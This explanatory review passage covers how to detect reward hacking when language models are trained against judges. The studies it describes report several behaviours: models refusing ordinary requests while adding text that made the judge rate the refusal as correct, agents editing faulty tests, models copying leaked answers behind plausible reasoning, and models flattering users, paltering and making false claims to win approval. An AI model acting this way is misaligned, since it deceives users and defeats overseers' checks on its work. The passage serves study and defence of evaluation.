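Sometimes accuracy stays flat because the model has no way to improve it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing human evaluators without making them better at their tasks. The tasks were to answer questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and argue for the answers, and to solve programming problems from the APPS dataset.

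Lukas Fluri and Aaryan Chandna, advised by Micah Carroll, set out to build on this work but ended up questioning it in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They ran the original code on the story questions, scoring the arguments with a reward model trained on general human preferences. As in the original study, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Before training, the model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

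Fluri and Chandna traced this to the code that prepared the stories, which cut them off after 482 tokens, often long before the passage that contained the answer. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to determine the answer. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples did not. GPT-4o chose the right answer at least 92% of the time when it had the full story, so it was probably a reasonable judge of this. The reward model had even less information, as it scored the arguments without seeing the story.

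If 87% of the questions are unanswerable and guessing gets half of those right, even a perfect reader would score only about 57%. The original model started at about 52% and ended at about 50%. Accuracy therefore could hardly have risen, but a more convincing argument could still earn a higher reward.

Fluri and Chandna then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Reward and accuracy now rose together. The main text of the ICLR Blogposts article reports that accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while its appendix gives 36% to 70%. The improvement is large in both cases. Accuracy dipped early in training because some responses reached the length limit before giving an answer, which may also have happened in the legal study. It recovered once the model had learned the format.

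A further run used Llama 3.1 but withheld the same information as the original code had. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the missing information prevented learning. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing information alone can't explain the fall in the original experiment. The older model or the order of reasons and answer must also have played a part. This contradicts the article's summary, which attributes the simulated reward hacking entirely to missing information. Still, if reward rose while accuracy stayed at chance, the accuracy results wouldn't confirm the gain.

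The original researchers told Fluri and his colleagues that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because human evaluators often lack the full facts too. This is a fair defence of using a judge that can't see the story, but it is less convincing for the model being trained, since few developers would train a model on questions whose answers they had cut out of the text.

Wen and colleagues' claim still holds in a narrower form. Fluri and Chandna didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators, so the finding that people were more easily misled by those particular models stands. They also didn't retrain the programming models, although they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, and they left out the second reward model for the story questions, which had the same missing text. The story experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary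 RLHF teaches a model to persuade when it could have learned to be right. Fluri and Chandna accept, however, that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

An evaluator can check for this problem before training by giving a person or a strong model exactly what the trained model will see and counting the questions they can answer. Training a second copy of the model with a reward for correct answers tests this more fully.

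### False claims that please an audience

If no scores are missing and the model could have answered correctly, training may have taught it to please the judge with false claims. El and Zou (2025) studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members, who chose between two messages. Training then made the models more likely to produce the preferred messages.

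Each message had a source, such as a product description or a news article, and GPT-4o checked the message against it. In one example, the trained model praised the "silicone material" of a watch case, though the description never mentioned silicone. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. With the training method that also taught the model to predict the audience's comments, the results were:

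| Model and task | Win rate above 50% | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

("Misleading" means misrepresentation for sales and disinformation for the other tasks.)

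The paper's abstract makes the pattern look stronger than it is. It reports relative increases, so a rise in disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% appears as a 188.6% increase. It also combines figures from different runs. The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from two different training methods, and the gain in votes and the rise in election disinformation come from two different models.

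With 1,024 messages per test, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. The rise for Qwen on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be chance. Five of the six rates rose, and so did both models' rates of populist rhetoric and unsafe encouragement, which suggests a real but mostly small tendency. Llama's social media posts are a clear exception because they won more often while containing less disinformation.

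El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain wasn't limited to simulated customers.

The detected falsehoods can account for only a small part of these wins. Each winning message adds at most half a win above the 50% baseline, so even if all of Llama's misleading sales pitches won, they would contribute about 1.3 of its 5.9 points. Qwen's misleading social media posts could contribute at most 2.4 of 7.5 points. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, most of the gain came from something else, such as a livelier style. Comparing the share of misleading messages among wins and losses would show whether the false claims helped.

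## What the measure wrongly counts and what it misses

In El and Zou's study, the wins that false claims can't explain may have come from livelier writing, which is a real improvement, or from misleading the audience without saying anything false. "Preferred but less accurate" is therefore an imperfect sign of reward hacking. It can wrongly count a less accurate model that won because its writing was livelier, and it can miss a model that exploited the judge without making more false claims.

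### A fuller answer with one more error

In an invented example, a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. The base model correctly replies that boiling diluted vinegar in it will work. The trained model gives the proportions, says how long to let the mixture stand and reminds the user to rinse twice. It also says that limescale is mostly magnesium carbonate, when it is mostly calcium carbonate. The measure would count a win for the trained model's answer as a degraded win, but most people asking this question would be right to prefer that answer.

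People share some of the preferences that look like judges' weaknesses. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' choices with those of human raters on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The models' choices differed from the human majority's about 15% of the time when the feature was list-like structure, but more than half the time when it was jargon or vagueness. A win due to list-like structure is therefore much weaker evidence of exploitation than a win due to jargon.

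One way to handle the kettle case is to weight errors by the harm they do. Suppose that in 1,000 answers the base model makes 50 trivial errors and 10 dangerous ones, while the trained model makes 85 trivial errors and 5 dangerous ones. The trained model makes 30 more errors, but if a dangerous error counts as much as ten trivial ones, total harm falls from 150 to 135. If a dangerous error counts as much as fewer than seven trivial ones, the trained model does more harm than the base model. Because the result depends on the weights, the evaluator should fix them before looking at the answers.

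Data can supply such weights. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied shopping assistants before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. A language model labelled the assistants' answers for four misleading habits. A regression then estimated how much each habit changed the value of the user's eventual decision, with the other three held fixed:

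| Habit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words (vague qualifiers) | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Paltering (true statements that mislead) | −0.49 | −0.89 |

On these figures, an evaluator could ignore empty rhetoric and should worry most about paltering. But the harm from paltering nearly doubled during training, so a weight for paltering based on the base model's answers would have been too low for the trained model. The labels are also uncertain, because human raters looking for the same habits agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

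Alternatively, the developer can decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable, say 2 points of accuracy in exchange for clearer answers. The trained model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the factual change lies above −2. The earlier example, with a measured 3-point fall and an interval from −7.4 to +1.4, would fail this test, even though that result doesn't establish that accuracy fell.

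In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents a rule against cheating and a tool for reporting faulty tests. This changed the share of problems they solved from 50.6% to 52.5%, with an interval for the difference from −5.4 to +9.2 points. Gomez points out that this rules out a large effect but doesn't confirm that there was none. Whether a developer could accept the result depends on the margin they had chosen, since a possible loss of 5.4 points is within a 6-point margin but exceeds a 5-point one.

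Neither method shows whether the judge noticed the error. To find out, the evaluator can point out the error and ask for a new verdict. A judge that still prefers the kettle answer has accepted a trade-off. If a judge changes its verdict in the telegraph example after learning the right year, its original verdict depended on not knowing that year.

### Accuracy lost for other reasons

Training a model on one narrow task can worsen its performance on another, even when the training doesn't reward a judge's approval. In *RH-Detect*, a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to label responses as hacking or clean. They measured how often it ranked a hacking response above a clean one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Training on multiple-choice items raised the score on such items from 0.587 to 0.999 but lowered the score on free-form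 responses from 0.783 to 0.492.

The labels in that experiment were fixed, so the loss did not come from training to please a judge. Training against a judge on essay requests could similarly damage a model's memory for dates. The judge might still prefer the essays for their style, and the evaluator would then see judge preference rise while accuracy fell.

The best reply is to test whether the model still has the information. In each of Liang and colleagues' shopping scenarios, the customer wanted a particular feature, and the assistant's instructions either said that the cheapest product had it, said that the product lacked it, or didn't say. Llama-3-8B claimed the feature for 11.8% of the products that lacked it before training and 67.9% after. When the instructions didn't say, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

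Forgetting facts can't explain this, because the facts were in the prompt. The model might have become worse at reading them, so Liang and colleagues also asked it a multiple-choice question and treated the probability of its answer as its belief. They calculated one minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and what the model told customers, which is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. This measure rose by 0.285. They conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

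The same test works for facts that a model has to remember. If the trained model picks 1858 in a multiple-choice question about the telegraph cable but writes 1866 in its essay, it hasn't forgotten the date. If it gives 1866 both times, it may have. But a multiple-choice answer only indirectly measures what a model has stored, and training may also have changed how the model handles that format.

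### Prompts without a factual answer

A birthday poem usually has no factual accuracy to compare. If an evaluator records the change in accuracy on poems as zero, they will treat the judge's whole gain on those prompts as unconfirmed, even though the trained model's poems may be better. The zeros also dilute real losses. If accuracy falls by 3 points on 600 factual prompts, adding 400 poems with a change of zero reduces the average fall to 1.8 points.

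It is better to leave such prompts out of the subtraction, report how many there were, and give the poems to readers who don't know which model wrote them.

The factual measure can't detect hacking on tasks it excludes. RH-Detect gives the example of a recommendation letter whose score depends partly on how many positive words it contains. The model adds superlatives instead of evidence about the candidate. An evaluator has to know the letter's purpose to classify this as a hack, and no factual check can provide that.

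### Winning favour without a false statement

Suppose training teaches a model to flatter users and changes nothing else. The judge prefers its answers, accuracy stays the same, and there are no more degraded wins than sampling noise would produce. The unconfirmed gain increases, but it would increase just as much if the model had learned to write more clearly.

Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, and produced a neutral and a flattering version of each answer. As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. On such questions, flattery alone could give a model a judge gain of 25 to 35 points. A sample of human choices would show that people don't share the judges' preference.

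Omission is harder to detect. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, an assistant says that a fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out its high risks. A claim-by-claim check would mark the statement as true. After the shopping assistant was trained on user satisfaction, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating, and paltering had increased more than the other three habits. Outright false claims also increased, though, and a factual check would have caught those. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the increases were much smaller, about 8% to 10% for each of the four habits.

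To detect an omission, the evaluator needs a list of what the answer should have contained. In the shopping experiment, the table of product features served as that list. Without one, judges may disagree about what is missing. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tried to score whether models had sanitised the legal texts they worked on, then dropped the score because it was inconsistent across judges.

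Precision misses padding because repeating a true claim doesn't make it false, but padding can sway language models that serve as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) padded 23 answers with repetitive lists. Two of the three judges each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Counting each distinct, relevant claim once and dividing by the answer's length would expose the padding.

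Needless refusals can raise a model's score only when the judge or reward gives credit for caution, as the first reward in Yao and colleagues' image study did. By contrast, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. Kireyev's own study of chat logs estimates that a refusal makes users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation, in seven of the 13 cases with precise estimates. Refusals are easy to count. In the criminal-law study, three judges agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals, and found them in 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries.

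### Exploits that the difference hides

The comparison doesn't show exploits that the base model already had, such as the headings when the base was a late checkpoint. This is right for measuring what training changed, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the judge is reliable also needs to measure how far it overrates the base model's own answers, as Zhou did.

A real gain in accuracy can also hide exploitation. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 test questions are neutral and 100 contain a user's mistaken belief. Training raises accuracy on the neutral questions from 70% to 76%, but it also teaches the model to agree with users, which lowers accuracy on the other 100 from 60% to 30%. Overall accuracy still rises by 2.4 points. If the judge's score rises too, comparing the two measures doesn't reveal the problem.

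Reporting the 100 questions separately would reveal the problem, but only an evaluator who already suspected this exploit would think to do so. The degraded-win rate might not reveal it either, because about 30 newly wrong answers could easily go unnoticed among those that sampling produces anyway.

### A twin trained without the loophole

Comparing a trained model with its base captures every effect of training. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, instead compared two models for each task, one trained with a planted loophole and one without. The tasks were maths and programming problems. In one maths version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the program that checked the answers also accepted any negative number.

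A model counts as a hacking model if it earns more reward than its twin, with each scored under its own rules. Single responses are labeled with a *counterfactual test*: a response is a hack if it earns the reward while the loophole exists and fails once the loophole is gone. When the loophole is a faulty checker, the test runs the response through a corrected one. When it is a leaked answer, the test replaces that answer with a wrong one and checks whether the model now fails. A model that solves the problem itself will pass either way.

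Invented figures show what the twin adds:

| Model | Earns the reward | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 40% |
| Twin trained without the loophole | 55% | 55% |
| Model trained with the loophole | 95% | 45% |

The model trained with the loophole is 5 percentage points more accurate than its base, so it isn't reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But it is 10 points less accurate than its twin, which was trained on the same problems by the same procedure, without the loophole, so the loophole accounts for that gap, apart from chance differences between runs. If both trained models had fallen to 35%, the cause would have been something they shared, such as forgetting.

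In Wang, Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the length of the written reasoning and the KL divergence from the starting model changed in similar ways whether or not there was a loophole. An evaluator who compared the hacking model only with its base could have mistaken these changes for signs of hacking.

The method requires the developer to know the loophole in order to remove it, and to pay for a second training run. In practice, the developer needs several runs of each kind because results vary.

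A judge's weaknesses are also harder to remove than a bug in a checker. If a judge overrates headings, the twin needs a judge that doesn't, and that judge may still overrate flattery. Zhou's control run, which rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, came close to a twin. But it removed all of the judge's influence, so it can't show which weakness caused the harm. The counterfactual test takes less work, because an evaluator can strip the headings from a winning answer and run the same judge again, but it too requires a guess about what the judge is responding to.

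For everyday use, Wang, Joshi and colleagues fall back on the initial model as the baseline, because a clean counterpart is rarely available. Their detection method, TRACE, cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points, forces it to answer immediately, and records how often the answer earns the reward. A model that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward after almost no reasoning, even if its full reasoning looks careful. TRACE flags a response when it reaches the reward earlier than the initial model does on average.

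In one maths experiment, TRACE came close to the maximum score of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. A language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model scored less than 0.1. TRACE can also help identify an unknown loophole. The researchers grouped responses by their TRACE scores and asked a language model what distinguished the groups, and it identified the leaked ID numbers.

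TRACE takes its threshold from the initial model, so if that model already uses the leaked answers, the threshold is too high and the method misses hacks. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold using a small set of problems known to have no loophole. TRACE also depends on tasks that take real reasoning to solve, so it would reveal little about a model that has only learned to add headings.

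### Outcome, conduct and intent

Reward hacking can be defined by its outcome, as in comparisons with a base model or a twin, or by what the model did. Quan and colleagues define it the second way, as "behavior that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task", whether or not the behavior arose in training. Their six categories are gaming a score through style, sycophancy, gaming an automated check, exploiting the test environment, tampering with the reward, and deception.

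This wording doesn't require a base model or a fall in accuracy. The letter full of superlatives counts as reward hacking, and a flattering answer can count even if all its facts are right, but forgetting a date doesn't.

A definition of reward hacking based on conduct can still depend partly on success. A failed attempt doesn't satisfy the evaluation signal, and Quan and colleagues labelled 41 failed attempts from one source, CheatBench, as neither hacking nor clean. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair faulty computer systems, keeps such cases in separate tiers. A judge rates how suspicious each run is, and this rating separates attempts from clear exploits. To count as a "successful exploit", a run must also have earned the reward.

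Gomez's study shows how far the two kinds of definition can diverge. The agents worked on nine programming problems whose tests were defective, for example because they rejected valid solutions. Gomez counted any edit to the test files as reward hacking, whatever the quality of the solution, and found 95 such runs. In 70 of them the agent's solution was correct. Only 10 had a wrong solution that the altered test passed, which is what a definition by outcome would count. (The other 15 were wrong solutions that didn't pass, or runs that Gomez couldn't classify.)

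Gomez chose the stricter rule because an evaluator can fix it in advance and apply it without judging whether a solution is correct, and because it matches both the policy given to some of the agents and the rule used in an earlier benchmark. The choice affects the measured rate of hacking more than it affects the study's conclusion. When all edits count, the reporting tool and the policy together cut hacking from 23.6% of runs to 5.3%. When edits with correct solutions are excluded, hacking falls from about 15% to 3.6%, almost the same relative reduction.

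Evaluators can sometimes design tasks so that the outcome reveals how an agent behaved. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes one such benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict the written task. An agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

Definitions by intent also depend on what the model was aiming at. They would separate a model that writes 1866 because it has the wrong date from one that has the right date and disregards it. Liang and colleagues' belief test is meant to measure this difference. A model's own explanations are poor evidence, since some of the hacking models in the TRACE experiments wrote plausible reasoning for answers they had copied. For the same reason, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instructs its judge to go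 by what a response does and disregard what it claims to be doing.

The definition should depend on the decision it informs. A developer choosing between releasing the trained model and keeping the base model needs to know about outcomes, including losses unrelated to the judge, because a wrong date is equally wrong for users whether the model forgot the right one or learned to replace it with something the judge prefers.

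To repair the training, a developer needs to know how the model behaved. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which call for changing what the model earns credit for, from loosely constrained environments, which call for fixing bugs or adding rules. A fall in accuracy doesn't show which repair is needed.

An agent's conduct also matters more than its results when a company decides how much freedom to give it. An agent that edits a faulty test and then solves the problem correctly has done no harm that time, but its operator now knows that it will alter tests. Evidence about its intent would help predict whether it would also alter a sound test so that a wrong solution passes.

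## Whether a judge can stand in for true quality

A poem or a piece of advice has no reference answer, so researchers often use a second judge instead of a factual check. Gao and colleagues' "gold" reward model was one such judge. The second judge is usually larger or more accurate than the one that supplied the training reward. From here on, a *reference judge* is any judge whose scores stand in for true quality.

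The training judge's scores need checking because judges make errors, so using another judge as the check is circular. If the training judge's score rises by 20 points and the reference judge's by 5, the 15-point difference shows that the two judges disagree about how much the model improved, but not which of them is right.

### When a difference between judges measures lost quality

Suppose both judges score on the same scale, and write each judge's score as true quality plus that judge's error. Then

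training judge's gain = true gain + change in the training judge's error

reference judge's gain = true gain + change in the reference judge's error

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the true gain and leaves only the two changes in error. The difference equals the unsupported part of the training judge's gain only if the reference judge's average error stays the same. But training makes answers that the training judge overrates more common, and if the reference judge overrates the same answers, its average error rises too.

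In an invented example, true quality and the two judges' errors all vary equally across the base model's answers, and neither error is related to quality. Training makes each answer more or less probable in proportion to its score from the training judge. This raises true quality by 10 points and the training judge's error by another 10. The reference judge's error rises by 10 points times the correlation between the two errors:

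| Correlation between errors | Training judge's gain | Reference judge's gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The true gain is 10 in every row, so the difference should also be 10, but only judges with unrelated errors produce that result. Judges that share a weakness make the problem look smaller, while judges with opposite weaknesses, such as one that likes long answers and one that likes short ones, make it look larger.

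Nobody can calculate this correlation without knowing true quality. Experiments in which researchers could inspect the answers or check them against known solutions give some idea of how often judges share errors.

### A reference judge misled along with the training judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b as their reference judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, which they had learned to do by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three instruction-tuned models against the smaller judges and scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts with both the training judge and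 the reference judge.

When models were trained with judges that didn't reason, the reference judge's scores rose and then fell, as in the curves Gao and colleagues found, even though most models reached the training judge's maximum score of 9. Larger training judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

Both scores rose with judges that reasoned. The reference judge's score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. Anyone comparing the two judges would have concluded that the models had improved greatly and that the reward was sound.

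Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 of the answers. In all of them, the model they had trained from Llama-3.1-8B declined an ordinary request and added text that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct. They had already written the judge's instructions to guard against such answers, and several further rewrites of the instructions didn't help. Reading a few answers or counting refusals would have revealed the problem at once.

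The reference judge helped create the training judge, so their errors were unlikely to be independent. Liu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training reasoning judges without the reference judge's written reasoning. Models trained against these judges misled only the judge they were trained against, and their scores from the reference judge fell. Judges trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning had probably picked up some of its weaknesses.

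Agreement on ordinary answers would not have shown which judge's exploits would also work on the reference judge. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that is 100 when two raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 against the reference judge and a 4-billion-parameter judge that did scored 85.9, but it was the second judge whose exploits also worked on the reference judge. Both scores come from answers that other models wrote before this training began, and those answers contained few or none of the exploits.

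Choosing a reference judge with no role in training would not have been enough of a precaution here. GPT-4.1 had no such role, and it judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing pairs of answers instead of scoring them. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, it preferred the Llama-based model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the model above DeepSeek-R1 and just below OpenAI's o3. The Llama-based model scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts, and the two models trained from Qwen did not do nearly as well as it did. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might have been harder to mislead.

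### How errors carry over, and how much a better judge helps

Maths problems allow a more exact test of shared errors, because a program can identify the wrong answers. Zhou's held-out judges all accepted more wrong answers after training, though to different degrees. Similarly, Wang trained small models on GSM8K, then tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge on wrong answers that the Qwen judges used in training had accepted.

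The measure is the rise in the share of wrong answers a judge accepts, divided by the largest rise possible. It is 0 if the judge is no easier to fool than before and 1 if it now accepts every wrong answer. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 with the Llama judge, so it was no more likely to accept them than ordinary mistakes. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, though some of the higher-end judge's cases were correct answers that the checking program had misread. This suggests that a second judge is most useful when the training judge is weak, since errors that get past a better judge are more likely to get past others. The evidence is thin because it comes from one second judge and one type of problem.

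A more accurate judge does leave less to exploit. Wang measured accuracy before training with the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. For the model with half a billion parameters, the results were:

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |
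| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |

Across the 12 pairings of model and judge, the correlation between AUC and how thoroughly training fooled the judge was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, training fooled the larger judge less. Across families, size alone was a poor predictor: the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 47%, 76% and 89%.

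Even the best of these judges went from accepting one in six wrong answers to accepting nearly half of them. In one example, it accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Some researchers expect the judge's lead over the model to matter more than the judge's accuracy. Wang's data can't settle this, because Wang measured the lead as the judge's AUC minus a constant for each model, and with only two models, the lead and the AUC rise and fall almost together. Two comparisons chosen in advance went against the idea. In one, the smaller model fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger model fooled the 7-billion-parameter one, even though the 3-billion-parameter judge had the greater lead over its model.

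The judges were all small models that answered yes or no without reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence about current frontier models. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

### What a fixed set of answers cannot reveal

An AUC measured before training describes how a judge performs on one collection of answers. Developers also use a fixed set of answers, the *audit set*, when they repair a judge. They find a bias, such as one towards length, correct the reward for it, and test the corrected reward on the audit set.

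Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this test can't establish whether the correction worked. They compare a model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original reward, and ask whether true quality rose and whether the model shifted towards some other feature that the reward favours but that doesn't make answers better. The correction succeeded if quality rose without such a shift. If the model shifted and quality didn't rise, one bias has replaced another, which they call *reward bias substitution*. If quality fell without a shift, the developer has overcorrected. If quality rose despite a shift, the result is mixed.

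Their theorem states that all four outcomes can follow from the same original reward, the same correction and the same audit set. Every score computed on the audit set is then identical in the four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in it. Only the starting model differs. The theorem assumes one answer per prompt and training that reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and a KL penalty. In that case the new probability of an answer is proportional to

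(starting model's probability) × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Under this formula, the starting model matters because training only reweights the answers that model already gives. If a correction makes long answers less common, any traits that tend to accompany length in that model's answers become less common too.

The proof uses normally distributed features and rewards that are linear in them, and a small invented example of the same type shows the mechanism. Suppose the original reward includes g points per unit of length, and the correction removes them. Multiplying a normal distribution by e^(aL), where L is length, shifts the average of any other feature X by a times the covariance of X and L. Removing the length reward therefore changes the average of X by

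−(g/β) × Cov(X, L)

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. Measure everything in standard deviations and let g/β be 1, so that the correction shortens answers by one standard deviation. Four starting models could then respond as follows:

| The starting model's longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally confident, worse | 0 | +0.3 | Successful correction |
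| Less confident, worse | +0.3 | +0.3 | Improvement with a new bias |
| Less confident, better | +0.3 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| Equally confident, better | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

("Less confident", "worse" and "better" stand for correlations with length of −0.3, −0.3 and +0.3.)

If the audit set contains, say, 500 answers by other models, knowing their true quality doesn't help, because the result depends on how length correlates with quality in the starting model's answers. An evaluator could estimate this correlation by building the audit set from the starting model's own answers. But long training makes some answers common that were once so rare that a sample would contain almost none of them.

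The theorem proves only that the four outcomes can look alike. An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows that a harmful case can arise in ordinary training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model with no length penalty and with two strengths of penalty, running each version four times. With the stronger penalty, average length was 170 tokens, down from 204 with no penalty, as intended. But the share of correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to which of its answers were right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so an evaluator who relied on that test would have missed the loss.

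Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both. How it lowered accuracy is less clear. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and some of that loss could come from the answers being shorter rather than from a shift towards confident answers.

Sampling from the trained models removes the ambiguity. In a second theorem, Lamparth and colleagues show that an evaluator can tell the four outcomes apart using answers from both the model trained on the original reward and the model trained on the corrected reward. The evaluator calculates the change in average true quality and in every other feature on a list of suspected biases. The theorem follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, but few developers make this comparison. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction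 methods and found none with enough reported results to establish success. For twelve of them, the developers had shown a gain in quality on the trained model's answers but had not reported the other biases.

A bias that isn't on the list can still grow unnoticed, and the true quality of the trained model's new answers still has to be measured. The length experiment used TriviaQA's reference answers for this. A reference judge that also favored confident answers might have scored the less accurate model higher, which would bring back the circularity.

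### When judges and people agree

None of this means that judges are usually wrong. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, compared a model with 7 billion parameters before and after training on a mixed reward. One part was a rubric score, another was a judge's overall score, and a third came from small programs that checked explicit requirements such as length. Four judges and three people then compared the two models' answers to 150 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. The judges saw each pair in both orders. In the last column, ties count as half a win:

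| Who compared | Trained model won | Tie | Base model won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7% | 26.7% | 14.7% | 72.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 56.7% | 26.7% | 16.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.0% | 23.3% | 14.7% | 73.7% |
| Majority of the three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% | 71.0% |

People declared more ties than the judges did, but the win rates are very close. Shared model families probably don't explain the judges' preference for the trained model. Two of the four judges shared a family with a model used in the reward, since GPT-5 wrote the rubrics and a smaller Qwen3.5 model graded answers during training. The other two, Claude and GLM, did not, and they favoured the trained model almost as strongly.

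The table compares totals, so people and judges could have reached the same total by preferring the trained model on different prompts. The three people were colleagues recruited for a quick check, not experts, and Weng and colleagues describe the comparison as diagnostic only. The instructions mentioned factuality, but a non-expert reading two polished answers may miss the same errors as a judge. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the judges' preference reflected what ordinary readers like, but weak evidence about accuracy.

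Other results from the same work are somewhat reassuring about accuracy. After Weng and colleagues trained two larger models on this reward, the models' scores on three maths and science tests with fixed answers mostly rose, and the largest fall was 0.7 points.

They also found that judges needed help checking requirements that a program could verify, such as a word limit or a required phrase. They took 100 prompts with such requirements and used the reward to rank 16 answers to each. When the reward used only the rubric and the overall score, the top answer met every requirement 48.0% of the time. Adding the programs' results raised this to 69.5%, though the figure can't reach 100% if some sets contain no fully compliant answer. So a judge is a poor replacement for a program that can check the requirements directly.

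### Giving the judge an opponent's view

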